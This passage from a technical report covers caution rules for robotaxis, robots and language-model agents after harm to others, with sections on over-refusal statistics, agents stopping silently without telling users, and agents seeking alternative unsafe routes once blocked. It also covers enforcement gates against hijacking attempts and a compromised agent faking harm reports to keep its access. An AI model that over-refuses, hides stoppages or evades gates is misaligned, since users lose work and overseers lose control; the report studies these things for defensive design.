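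Two mistakes are easier to see in the notation than in the English sentence. The strict definition of "until" requires the release to happen eventually, so if a recording ends while the car is still waiting beside the crash, it counts as a violation even though the car has done nothing wrong. A designer should instead use the "weak until" from logic, which doesn't require the release to happen.

The other mistake is a release condition that is true too early. If *release* already holds when the trigger occurs, the formula requires nothing of the car. Cruise's robotaxi lost track of the woman before hitting her, so defining *release* as "the car detects no injured person" could have ended the caution while she was still in danger. The definition in the table avoids this by requiring the car to have located everyone involved.

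Software can check a rule of this kind against a log of the trip. *FixDrive* (2025), a project that repairs automated driving software, finds violations in simulated drives using Chinese and Singaporean traffic laws that had already been translated into a similar language.

A checker can also measure by how much the car met or broke a rule. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a *robustness* score, which is positive when the car meets the rule. With a limit of 12 m/s, a car traveling at 11.5 m/s scores 0.5 and a car at 15 m/s scores −3. An engineer can use the score to distinguish a car that slowed slightly too little from one that did not react. Speed and distance have different units, so the engineer has to put them on a common scale before combining them.

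### How observed harm changes the safe distance

RSS can supply values for *v* and *g*. Its formula for following distance is the smallest gap that lets a car stop behind another car that brakes suddenly:

*d* = *vr* × *ρ* + ½ × *a* × *ρ*² + (*vr* + *a* × *ρ*)² ÷ (2 × *b*) − *vf*² ÷ (2 × *B*)

Here *vr* is the speed of the rear car and *vf* is the speed of the car in front. The rear car's response time is *ρ*, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

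Suppose both cars are traveling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of 2 m/s², and that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *vr* × *ρ* | Distance the rear car covers at its current speed before it responds | 15 × 0.5 | 7.5 m |
| ½ × *a* × *ρ*² | Extra distance if it is accelerating at the time | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
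| (*vr* + *a* × *ρ*)² ÷ (2 × *b*) | Distance it needs to brake from its new speed of 16 m/s | 16² ÷ 8 | 32.0 m |
| *vf*² ÷ (2 × *B*) | Distance the front car covers while braking, which the formula subtracts | 15² ÷ 16 | −14.1 m |
| *d* | Minimum gap | Sum | 25.7 m |

The last term reduces the minimum gap because a braking car still moves forward, which leaves room for the car behind. If the front car crashes into something and stops dead, that term drops to zero and the minimum gap becomes 39.8 m. Both cars' speeds and brakes are the same as before, so the extra 14 m comes entirely from a different assumption about what the front car might do.

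Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected this assumption for everyday driving because treating every car ahead as stationary would prevent normal traffic flow. If cars are 4.5 m long and travel at 15 m/s, a lane can carry about 1,790 cars an hour with gaps of 25.7 m, but only 1,220 with the 39.8 m gaps this assumption requires. Cities would not accept losing about a third of their road capacity all day. Near a crash, the assumption is reasonable because the car ahead may hit a wreck or a person, and it reduces traffic flow for only a few seconds.

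If the assumption changes suddenly, the car may have to brake hard enough to surprise the driver behind. A car following at exactly 25.7 m becomes 14 m too close the instant the trigger occurs. RSS then requires it to brake, after its response time, at the full rate *b* (4 m/s² in this example) until the gap is safe again.

The car can respond more gently if the designer accepts a short period of extra risk. Suppose it holds its speed for the half-second response time, then brakes at 2 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, slowing to 12 m/s. If the car in front has kept going at 15 m/s, the gap has grown to 27.9 m. At 12 m/s, the formula requires 27.4 m, even if the front car stops dead. This calculation gives the requirement's limits of 12 m/s, 27.5 m and 2 seconds.

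During those two seconds, the car might still hit the car ahead if it stopped dead. The safety proof for RSS does not cover this period, because it assumes that the car starts from a safe distance under the values in use. To remove this gap in protection, a designer has to make the car keep the longer distance before anything goes wrong, at least where crashes are common.

### What IEEE 2846 and IEEE 3321 cover

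IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, gives a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in certain driving scenarios. The assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behavior, which IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) defines as behavior that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

That definition can support different assumptions at different times. On an ordinary street, the car ahead almost never stops instantly. When the cars in front are swerving around a collision, one of them could well hit something.

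The overview also quotes a German regulation that allows an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives a minimum gap of 28.5 m in the example. This limit is based on what brakes can do, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a car slows when it hits something. A car that hits a parked truck at 15 m/s and stops within a meter decelerates at about 112 m/s², more than ten times the German figure.

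IEEE 3321 is a recommended practice for applying the earlier standard. According to IEEE (2025), it covers how to choose values for the assumptions in a given context, how to update them as a scenario unfolds, and how to validate them by analyzing the safety model's resulting behavior. A developer could use this guidance to justify removing the front car's braking credit after a crash, but IEEE's summary does not list a nearby crash as a reason to update. The developer would have to write that trigger into the requirement.

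IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction, according to IEEE's *WG*, the page of the working group behind both documents. This matters for third-party harm because a false detection would change the assumptions for no reason, and a missed one would leave them unchanged. Following either document does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. IEEE (2026) reported in May that an amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds scenarios and types of road user.

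### Fixed modes and adaptive margins

A planner can adjust its margins continuously as it learns how other drivers behave, whereas the state machine switches between fixed sets of limits. The planner in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) records how sharply each nearby vehicle has accelerated, braked or swerved. It begins by assuming very steady driving. Whenever a vehicle does something outside the range seen so far, the planner widens the range for that vehicle and recalculates everywhere that vehicle could go next.

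The planner then computes two paths that begin the same way. The first makes good progress if the other drivers do as predicted, and the second avoids every place they could reach. The car can therefore keep moving while still being able to switch to the second path.

Yang and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on recorded highway traffic. The planner's car approached at 20 m/s while another vehicle moved one lane to the right, paused, then abruptly cut across again. They compared the adaptive planner with one that treated its predictions as correct and one that always allowed for acceleration or braking of up to 3 m/s².

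| Planner | Runs with a collision | Closest distance to another vehicle | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts its predictions | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
| Always assumes the worst case | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |
| Adapts its margins | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |

The adaptive planner avoided collisions at nearly the speed of the trusting planner, while the permanently cautious one was about 18 percent slower than the trusting one. The evidence is limited, since each planner faced 33 small variations on one scene. Zero collisions in 33 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9 percent. A distance of 1.48 m may be acceptable from another car, but it is very little room beside a person lying in the road.

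Yang and colleagues also used tenth-scale model cars and modified one to drive erratically, like an impaired driver. The planner's margins grew quickly as the erratic car cut in, and stayed smaller in another run with a steadier car. This is evidence that a machine can become more cautious around a driver who behaves strangely. But the erratic car was cutting into the planner's own path and put nobody else at risk, so the experiment did not test a response to third-party harm.

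The method would also miss part of the danger in a crash. If a car hits a pedestrian and swerves, the planner widens the margin around that car. But because it learns about each vehicle separately, it would not leave more room for the pedestrian, people running to help or drivers who have not reacted yet. The range for each vehicle only grows, so the planner has a trigger and a response but no release condition.

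Fixed modes are cruder but much easier to check, because a log shows when the car entered heightened caution and whether it met the limits. A sensible design would use both methods. The heightened state would set a maximum speed and a minimum gap, and the adaptive planner could tighten those limits but never loosen them. Both methods can also use the same signal. A survey by Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles*, describes cars that calculate a continuous risk score and use it to lengthen the following distance or switch modes.

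### A matching rule for software agents

The same five parts work for a language-model agent. Suppose that one agent has corrupted records in a customer database that several others use. The rule for the others could be:

- Trigger: an automatic check, a person or another agent flags damage to the records.
- Response: the agent takes no irreversible actions, does not use the suspect records or anything made from them, and reports to its principal.
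- Time limit: the restrictions apply from the agent's next action, and the report goes out within five minutes.
- Release condition: the database administrator on duty approves a return to normal work.
- Exceptions: the agent may finish a step that would leave data unusable if it stopped halfway, and may save new copies under new names.

The restrictions start with the agent's next action because elapsed time is a poor measure of how much an agent has done. An agent may delete a thousand files in two seconds or wait an hour for a reply.

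"Irreversible" needs a definition as well. A practical definition is a list of tool actions and the circumstances in which they can't be undone, such as deleting a file, overwriting the only copy, sending a message outside the company or making a payment. Overwriting a file is reversible if the system keeps old versions, so the same command can be on the list for one folder and not for another.

Naming the person who can release the agent prevents it from deciding for itself that the problem is over or taking a teammate's word for it. The rule should name a role that somebody always fills. If only one employee can release the agents and she is on vacation, her colleagues will soon look for a way around the rule.

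### What software outside the model can enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI already ask their models to behave in some of these ways, but a model can misread or ignore an instruction. Microsoft points out that a model receives its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in the same stream as documents, tool results and text an attacker may have written. It concludes that such instructions are useful but not enforceable. A *gate* is a separate program that inspects each action an agent proposes and can block it.

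Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proved that the rules such a gate can enforce are those of the form "never do this" whose violations it can recognize from what has happened so far. A gate cannot enforce a duty to do something eventually, such as Ray's example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate cannot take back a payment that has gone out, and blocking the payment would penalize an agent that was about to send the confirmation.

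The duty to report has the same weakness. A five-minute deadline lets an auditor see that the agent failed to report, but blocking its actions cannot make it write a message. The designer can instead prohibit the agent from doing anything else until it has reported. It is simpler to have the surrounding software send a basic alert and let the agent add the details.

| Part of the rule | Can a gate enforce it? | Method |
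|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sometimes | Reliable if a recorded fact sets it off, less so if a model has to judge |
| No irreversible actions | Yes | Block every action on the list |
| No reuse of suspect work | Mostly | Label the work and whatever depends on it |
| Report to the principal | Indirectly | Block other actions until the report goes out |
| Release by a named person | Yes | Accept approval only from that person's verified account |

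The trigger is the weak point of such a requirement. A gate can easily respond to a recorded fact, such as an audit marked "failed", but recognizing that a teammate's code is a cheat requires judgment, usually by another model. Ray used two such judges to screen the calls of a small agent facing hijacking attempts, with 949 trials for each. The stricter judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls, and the agent's success rate on its tasks fell from 25 to 18 percent. The other judge blocked only 12 percent of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded, a drop that could be due to chance.

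Blocking one action can also lead an agent to try another. When Ray repeated 389 of the tasks with and without the stricter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 succeeded only with it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, cites measurements in which models found other unsafe routes after a direct violation failed. A rule against deletion should therefore cover every tool that can destroy data, including scripts the agent writes.

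A gate that blocks forbidden actions doesn't necessarily make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports cases in which such a gate raised the share of tasks that agents completed, because it stopped early mistakes that would have silently corrupted data the agents needed later.

### Tools available in 2026

Several companies and research groups have released tools that could enforce parts of this rule. No tool offers heightened caution as a ready-made feature, so a company would have to combine them.

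For irreversible actions, the most direct method is to try each command somewhere harmless first. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Google DeepMind, runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It observes what the command does, then makes the changes permanent only if the rules allow them. This catches a deletion hidden inside a script, which a gate that checks only the command's name could miss.

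Tether also labels files and keeps the labels attached when an agent copies the contents. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to upload a harmless report, but after it copies a confidential inventory into the same file, the software blocks an identical upload command. The same method could stop agents from passing on corrupted records if the label were "suspect" instead of "sensitive".

Sistla and colleagues tested a single policy on two sets of coding tasks. The policy blocked every attack that the system could fully trace, but it also wrongly blocked something in 2.3 percent of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0 percent in the other. The system can block connections to a database or a background program altogether, but it cannot follow data through them in detail, which is a serious limitation for the corrupted customer database.

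Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, track influence among several agents. Their tool, FORGE, records which messages, files and tool results could have affected each action. It uses Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from old ones. A designer could adapt their published rules as follows:

```
Suspect(x) :- Flagged(x).
Suspect(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Suspect(y).
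Deny(a) :- Submit(a), Suspect(a).
Deny(a) :- Irreversible(a), HarmReported(), not Released().
```

Work is suspect if somebody has flagged it or if it depends on other suspect work. The software blocks any suspect submission. After a report of harm, it also blocks irreversible actions until someone releases the agent.

The second line can spread the label too far. If reading a file counts as depending on it, one flagged file in a shared record could make all the team's later work suspect. The designer could limit this by keeping the flagged work out of the shared record or by letting the named person clear individual files.

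*NOMOS* (2026) is better suited to the release. It turns a written policy into rules that either forbid an action while some fact is true or block it until some fact becomes true. It keeps the original policy sentence beside each rule for auditors. The facts can come only from real tool results and the user's own messages, so neither the agent nor a teammate can release the agent by stating that it has permission.

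The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gate of this kind, AgentCore Policy, which became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Around the end of July, AWS released Dogwood, a policy language whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example rule that lets an agent sell shares only if it received approval for the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. Before enforcing a rule, companies can run it in a mode that records its decisions without blocking anything.

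Such rules can fail because of timing. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 total limit. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third. Similarly, an agent may already have several deletions under way when harm is discovered, so the software should check the agent's state again just before each deletion takes effect.

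Dogwood also does not yet support rules about what must eventually happen, such as a duty to report, though AWS plans to add them. The automated analysis that AWS offers for its simpler policy language does not cover rules that refer to the past, so a long set of these rules is harder to check for mistakes.

The state machine can also lose its record of the heightened state. AWS's rules can look back at most 24 hours within a single session, and each new session starts with an empty history. If that history holds the only record of the corrupted database, an agent could return to normal after a weekend or by starting a new session. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification can allow, warn about, deny or escalate an action, but it leaves this record to the software that runs the agent. That software should store the heightened state where no agent can change it, and check it at the start of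 every session.

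## False alarms, deliberate triggering and too much caution

Because harm is rare, most alarms will be false even with a good detector. Much of the downside of heightened caution therefore comes from slowing or stopping unnecessarily. Nobody has measured this downside for agents that react to third-party harm. The closest evidence comes from cars that brake without a reason, robots that freeze in crowds and language models that refuse harmless requests.

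### Cars that brake for nothing

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car slows for an obstacle that isn't there. The table combines four federal investigations by NHTSA: *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) on Teslas, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) on the Honda Insight and Passport, *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) on Daimler's heavy trucks, and a 2024 notice on the Honda CR-V and Accord.

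| Vehicles | Reports | Reports of a crash | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 25,900 | 0 | 0% |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Honda CR-V and Accord (complaints to NHTSA only) | 1,294 | 31 | 2.4% |
| Daimler trucks | 347 | 24 | 6.9% |

These shares don't measure how often false braking causes a crash. People are more likely to complain after a crash, and many of the reports are unproven. Honda told NHTSA that some customers may have misunderstood the system, and a jury later cleared the company in a lawsuit over the CR-V and Accord, according to Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*.

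The Teslas typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds while cruise control or a related system was on. They stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA closed the Tesla case in June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, though it did not rule out a defect. The other three investigations concern automatic emergency braking, which can brake much harder.

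The truck cases show the risk of relying on averages. Daimler said that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by about 5 mph, yet 13 reports alleged an injury and one involved a death. Design also matters, since trucks of the same models and years with a different braking system, Wabco's OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims.

In the sample driving requirement, the car slows from 15 to 12 m/s, or by about 7 mph, which is milder than the braking in most of the Tesla complaints. But a robotaxi has no driver to press the accelerator when the software is wrong, and the motorcycle that hit a Zoox test car in Las Vegas shows that unnecessary braking can hurt the person behind.

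### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot in a crowd may stop because it predicts that people could move into every path ahead. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, studied this "freezing robot problem" and argued that better predictions of each individual would not solve it. The robot also has to expect people to make room for one another and for the robot. In a study of 488 runs in a university dining hall, a planner that ignored this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that accounted for it.

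*HiCrowd* (2026) measured the lost time in simulations. When simulated pedestrians reacted to the robot, a standard avoidance method called ORCA hit nobody, but in 23 percent of runs it failed to arrive within three times the duration of a direct trip. A method that followed groups already moving in a suitable direction always arrived, and took 19 seconds on average compared with ORCA's 43. When the pedestrians ignored the robot, ORCA collided in 26 percent of runs and the crowd-following method in 12 percent. A physical robot using the crowd-following method also made 20 trips across a busy science museum without freezing or hitting anyone, with a supervisor holding its handle.

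Training a robot not to freeze can leave it with too little caution. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a robot to move through simulated crowds of up to 21 people in a 3-by-3-meter space. It reached its goal in more than 99 percent of runs but avoided collisions in only 86 percent.

People cooperate less reliably with a robot after an accident, because someone running to help an injured person may not notice it. A hospital cart that detects an emergency should therefore move to a doorway or side corridor while it still can. If it waits until no path looks safe, it will freeze in the path of a stretcher.

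### Models that refuse harmless work

Researchers call a language model's refusal of a harmless request *over-refusal*, and they test for it with requests that look dangerous but aren't. In August 2026, Jordan gave six models several public sets of such requests (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). The table shows the share of requests the models refused in three of these sets.

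| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, with the provider's filter | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The models score almost perfectly on XSTest, an older test, but not on the newer ones. The test requests are meant to be confusing, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, about three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals came from a separate filter that stopped the request before the model finished answering. Such a filter can add false alarms that the model alone would not have raised.

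Specialists may have harmless requests refused more often. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused harmless biology research requests in 20 percent of trials, and three models refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused harmless requests more often than borderline ones, at 58 percent compared with 52 percent.

Over-refusal can even stop safety work. In *BioFirewall* (2026), models had to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of 100 harmless sequences and 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. An agent that over-refuses in the same way might decline to open the damaged records it was supposed to investigate.

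Tool-using agents more often make the opposite mistake and go ahead when they should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, such as a contradiction between two files, so that the agent should carry out one and stop the other. On average, the models were right on 81 percent of the tasks they should have carried out and 59 percent of those they should have stopped. In 18 percent of the runs that called for stopping, the agent held back but did not clearly tell the user, who would then not know that anything needed fixing.

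An agent may abandon a task because it is too difficult rather than out of caution. In the cybersecurity tests in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gave up in about 40 percent of the runs it failed, and another in under 10 percent. The first model wrote in one run that it had exhausted its attempts, which suggests difficulty rather than worry about harm. A company that counts unfinished tasks needs to find out why its agents stopped.

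### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a power outage in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major intersections. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak, and Waymo's self-driving cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to a larger fleet. It did not publish how many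 cars stalled or for how long.

Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet with information about regional outages, so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for first responders.

The outage shows what can happen when many agents share a trigger, though it was not third-party harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises requests to 60 a minute, 200 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the last will wait another five. Cutting unnecessary requests to bring the total down to 30 a minute would prevent the backlog without extra staff.

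The outage also disrupted cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). More staff would not have helped a car that couldn't reach them. The article raised the possibility that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake, flood or fire. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a center for the study of internet law and policy, points out that an operator may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if its system treats each car as independent.

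### How caution spreads

The expected-harm rule can go wrong when a designer applies it to one car at a time, because the harm from stopping depends on how many other cars stop. Imagine 1,000 robotaxis that each stop needlessly for one minute in every thousand. If they stop at random times, about one is stationary at any moment and traffic goes around it. But if they all stop in the same minute, they can block traffic across a city, even though each car loses the same amount of time on average.

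Caution can also spread from agent to agent. If each cautious agent makes *m* others cautious on average, and *m* is below 1, one false alarm affects an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *m*) agents in total. That is 2 agents when *m* is 0.5, and 10 when it is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the alarm can keep spreading until there are no more agents to affect.

In the example of the damaged customer database, the backup agent pauses because names are missing. A billing agent then pauses because there is no fresh backup, and a third agent reports the missing invoices as new damage. Each report should include the original observation, so that three reactions to the same blank names do not look like three separate problems. A pause should not count as evidence of harm. Similarly, a robotaxi that treats a line of stopped cars as a warning should not count cars from its own fleet that have stopped only as a precaution.

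### Faked harm

Anyone who can fake the trigger can slow or stop the agent. Security researchers showed that a commercial driver-assistance system could mistake a projected image of a pedestrian for a real person. On a closed road, the car braked from 18 to 14 mph. Its radar and ultrasonic sensors did not prevent the mistake.

The researchers' defense checks whether a detected object's lighting, surface, depth and surroundings fit those of a real one. In tests with seven road sign detectors, it cut the success rate of fake signs from a range of 81 to 99.7 percent down to 0.01 percent. Because the tests used signs, they don't establish how well the defense would recognize a faked injury.

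Safety filters for language models have a similar weakness. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) reports that attackers can exploit a filter's false positives to block a legitimate user's requests. Users can remove this threat by inspecting the software and configuration files on their own computers. The paper also recommends that developers test how filters handle harmless requests.

Harm caused by others is in one way easier to fake than an obstacle, because nothing has to be in the agent's path. Two people could stage a fight to stop a delivery robot nearby. The sample rule for software agents lets any agent trigger the restrictions by reporting damaged records, so a compromised agent could file a false report to stop another agent from revoking its access.

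### Defenses and their costs

A graded response limits the disruption a false alarm causes, so an attacker gains little by triggering one. But a mild response may be too weak when the harm is real. In the Cruise crash, holding a steady 15 mph would have left a margin of only about a meter.

Requiring confirmation from a second source removes many false alarms but misses more real harm. With two independent detectors as good as the one in the base-rate calculation, requiring both to agree cuts false alarms from 1 percent of harmless scenes to 0.01 percent, but also cuts the share of harm caught from 95 percent to about 90. Confirmation also takes time, and it fails if the same trick fools both detectors. A car that waited for its radar to confirm every pedestrian might hit someone whom only the camera had detected. It is safer for the car to slow down on one signal and require a second before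 stopping, unless a collision is imminent. After a colleague's report, a software agent can hold off on deleting anything, then check the database itself before it pauses other work.

The sample driving rule keeps a car cautious until it has located everyone involved. After a false alarm there may be nobody to find, so the car could stay slow for the rest of the trip. To prevent this, a designer could set a time limit that ends mild caution once the car is well past the scene and has detected nothing further for 30 seconds. But the limit could expire while a real victim is hidden from view, so it should never release a car that has stopped because someone may be underneath it. When a software agent's time limit expires, the agent should remind the person in charge rather than return to normal work.

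Human release worked well for the Tesla drivers because they were in the car and could see that the road was clear. A remote worker has less information, costs money and may be busy with 200 other cars. Operators should reserve human release for cases where a mistake could do serious harm, and hire enough workers for the busiest hour, not the average one. They also need a plan for when a car loses its connection. A car that may have hit someone should stay still, while one that stopped for a dark traffic light could pull into a clear parking space.

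An operator can also limit how many agents react at once. For example, it might let the cars nearest a crash stop and reroute the others. This requires central coordination, which may fail in the same outage that makes it necessary. A strict limit could also force a car to keep driving toward an injured person because too many others had already stopped. The limit should therefore apply to distant cars and never override a car that detects a person in danger. In the case of the damaged database, every agent can hold off on irreversible actions while one investigates and the rest continue work that is easy to undo.

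### Whether the costs defeat the idea

A critic could argue that agents should ignore harm caused by others altogether, because an agent that did so would not brake for an imaginary crash or stop for a staged fight. The critic might add that if nearly all alarms are false, the few correct ones cannot make up for them.

Whether that is true depends on the response. With the invented figures used to explain the expected-harm rule ($1 million per injury and $1 of delay), slowing for an alarm that is right 1 percent of the time prevents $5 of harm on average. Slowing is still worthwhile if it causes fewer than four injuries per million alarms.

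The Tesla investigation does not prove that a real car could meet that standard. Even with no collisions in 25,900 reports, the true collision rate could be as high as about 1 in 8,600. It may be far lower, since drivers probably left many mild slowdowns unreported, but a designer would need much more data to know.

The critic is right about stronger responses. Stopping in a traffic lane for several minutes costs far more than $5, so an alarm that is right 1 percent of the time would not justify it in this example. If a robot has a poor detector and can only carry on or stop until a remote worker answers, its designer should leave the behavior out until the robot has a better detector or more options.

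For software agents, removing the trigger for heightened caution would probably worsen the more common mistake, which is failing to stop. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, when a problem emerged partway through a task, 74 percent of the failures to stop came after the agent had received the warning sign in a tool's output. Those agents needed to respond better to the evidence they had, for example by saving a copy or asking the user before the next irreversible step.

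## Testing whether the agent behaves as required

A car that slows down beside a crash may have slowed for another reason, such as a red light or the car in front. To find out whether it reacted to the crash, a tester has to run a *paired-scenario test*, which compares the car's behavior in the same scene with and without the crash. The tester can also replace the crash with a harmless look-alike to see whether the car recognizes harm or slows for anything unusual.

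Engineers call the general method *metamorphic testing*. It is useful when people can't specify the correct output for an input but can say how the output should change when the input changes. For example, nobody knows exactly how fast a car should drive down a given street, but it should go slower if another driver has just hit somebody there.

*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automated this method for driving software. The program turns traffic rules into tests of the form "given, when, then". For example, given that the car is approaching an intersection, when the program adds a red light to the recorded scene, then the car should drive more slowly than in the original scene. A test for third-party harm can take the same form, with a collision in the next lane in place of the red light.

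Other tests check that the software does not react to harmless changes. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes one that slightly alters the background and requires the software's error to stay under a threshold. A test of caution near harm could add a parked tow truck with its lights off and nobody working around it, because a tow truck at work is a real reason to slow down. A test for a coding agent could include a test file that looks broken but works as intended.

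The invented results below are for three cars, each tested on 100 scenes in all three versions.

| Car | Slowed for the crash | Slowed with no crash | Slowed for the look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 90 | 85 | 88 |
| C | 90 | 5 | 80 |

A test that used only crashes would give all three cars the same score, even though only car A does what the designer wanted. Car B drives slowly everywhere, and car C slows for anything that resembles a crash.

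### What to measure

| Measure | For a car | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | Share of crash scenes in which it meets its speed and gap limits on time | Share of runs with damaged data in which it follows every restriction and reports |
| False-response rate | Share of harmless scenes in which it slows | Share of harmless runs in which it pauses or raises an alarm |
| Delay | Seconds from the impact to the first slowing | Actions taken between reading about the damage and changing course |
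| Size of the change | Difference in speed from the no-crash run at the same point on the road | Actions it drops or replaces, compared with the no-damage run |
| Time to release | Seconds from the release condition becoming true to normal driving | Actions from a valid approval to normal work |
| New harm | Collisions and hard braking among the vehicles behind | Missed backups, or data left half-moved |

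Testers should report false responses to look-alikes separately from those to ordinary scenes. Look-alikes are deliberately difficult, so a car may slow for 10 percent of them but rarely slow needlessly on a normal trip.

The tester also has to decide how much slowing counts as a response. One possible model is the US rule on automatic emergency braking for new light vehicles from September 2029, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. It treats braking as having started once the car slows at 0.15 g (about 1.5 m/s²). It also tests two situations that only resemble hazards, a steel plate lying flat on the road and a gap between two stationary vehicles. A car approaching either one at 80 km/h must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of braking.

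Neither threshold suits heightened caution. A car that eases off the accelerator may never reach 0.15 g, so the tester would record a correct response as no response. The gentle braking in the sample driving requirement is 2 m/s², so a car could brake like that for every steel plate and still pass. It is better to compare the paired runs and count a response when the car is at least 1 m/s slower than it was at the same point in the run without the crash.

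### How many runs are enough

Suppose that a car responds correctly in a share *p* of all crash scenes. The chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without a failure is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the tester wants a car at the minimum acceptable success rate to have at most a 5 percent chance of passing by luck:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(*p*)

For a success rate of 95 percent, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, so the tester needs 59 runs. For 99 percent, it is 298.1, so the tester needs 299.

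| Success rate to demonstrate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The tester has to choose a column before starting. Someone who plans 59 runs, sees one failure and continues to 93 gives the car a second chance to pass. A car with a 95 percent success rate would then pass about 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5.

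A small sample is weak evidence even when every run succeeds. In Zhang's software-repair experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 escalated in all seven runs under some conditions. That result supports only the claim that the model escalates at least 65 percent of the time under those conditions.

Measuring the rate of false responses takes far more runs because the acceptable rate is so low. To show that a car slows needlessly in fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless scenes, a tester needs nearly 30,000 such scenes without a false response. That is impractical on a test track, but testers can easily collect harmless scenes from ordinary driving.

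The formula works only if the runs are independent. If a simulator repeats a scene exactly, all 299 runs will produce the same result and count as only one piece of evidence. Changing the color of the victim's coat adds very little, because software that can't recognize a person lying on a car's hood will probably fail whatever color the coat is.

Statisticians can estimate how much repeated runs are worth. If each scene has *m* runs, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a scene are (0 for unrelated and 1 for identical), then *n* runs are worth about

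*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. Most of Vaid's experiments used 84 agents per condition, made up of 14 programming problems with six agents each. If *ρ* were 0.5, those 84 agents would be worth 84 ÷ 3.5 = 24. A perfect score would then support a success rate of about 88 percent instead of 96. Vaid allowed for differences between problems by comparing the conditions within each one.

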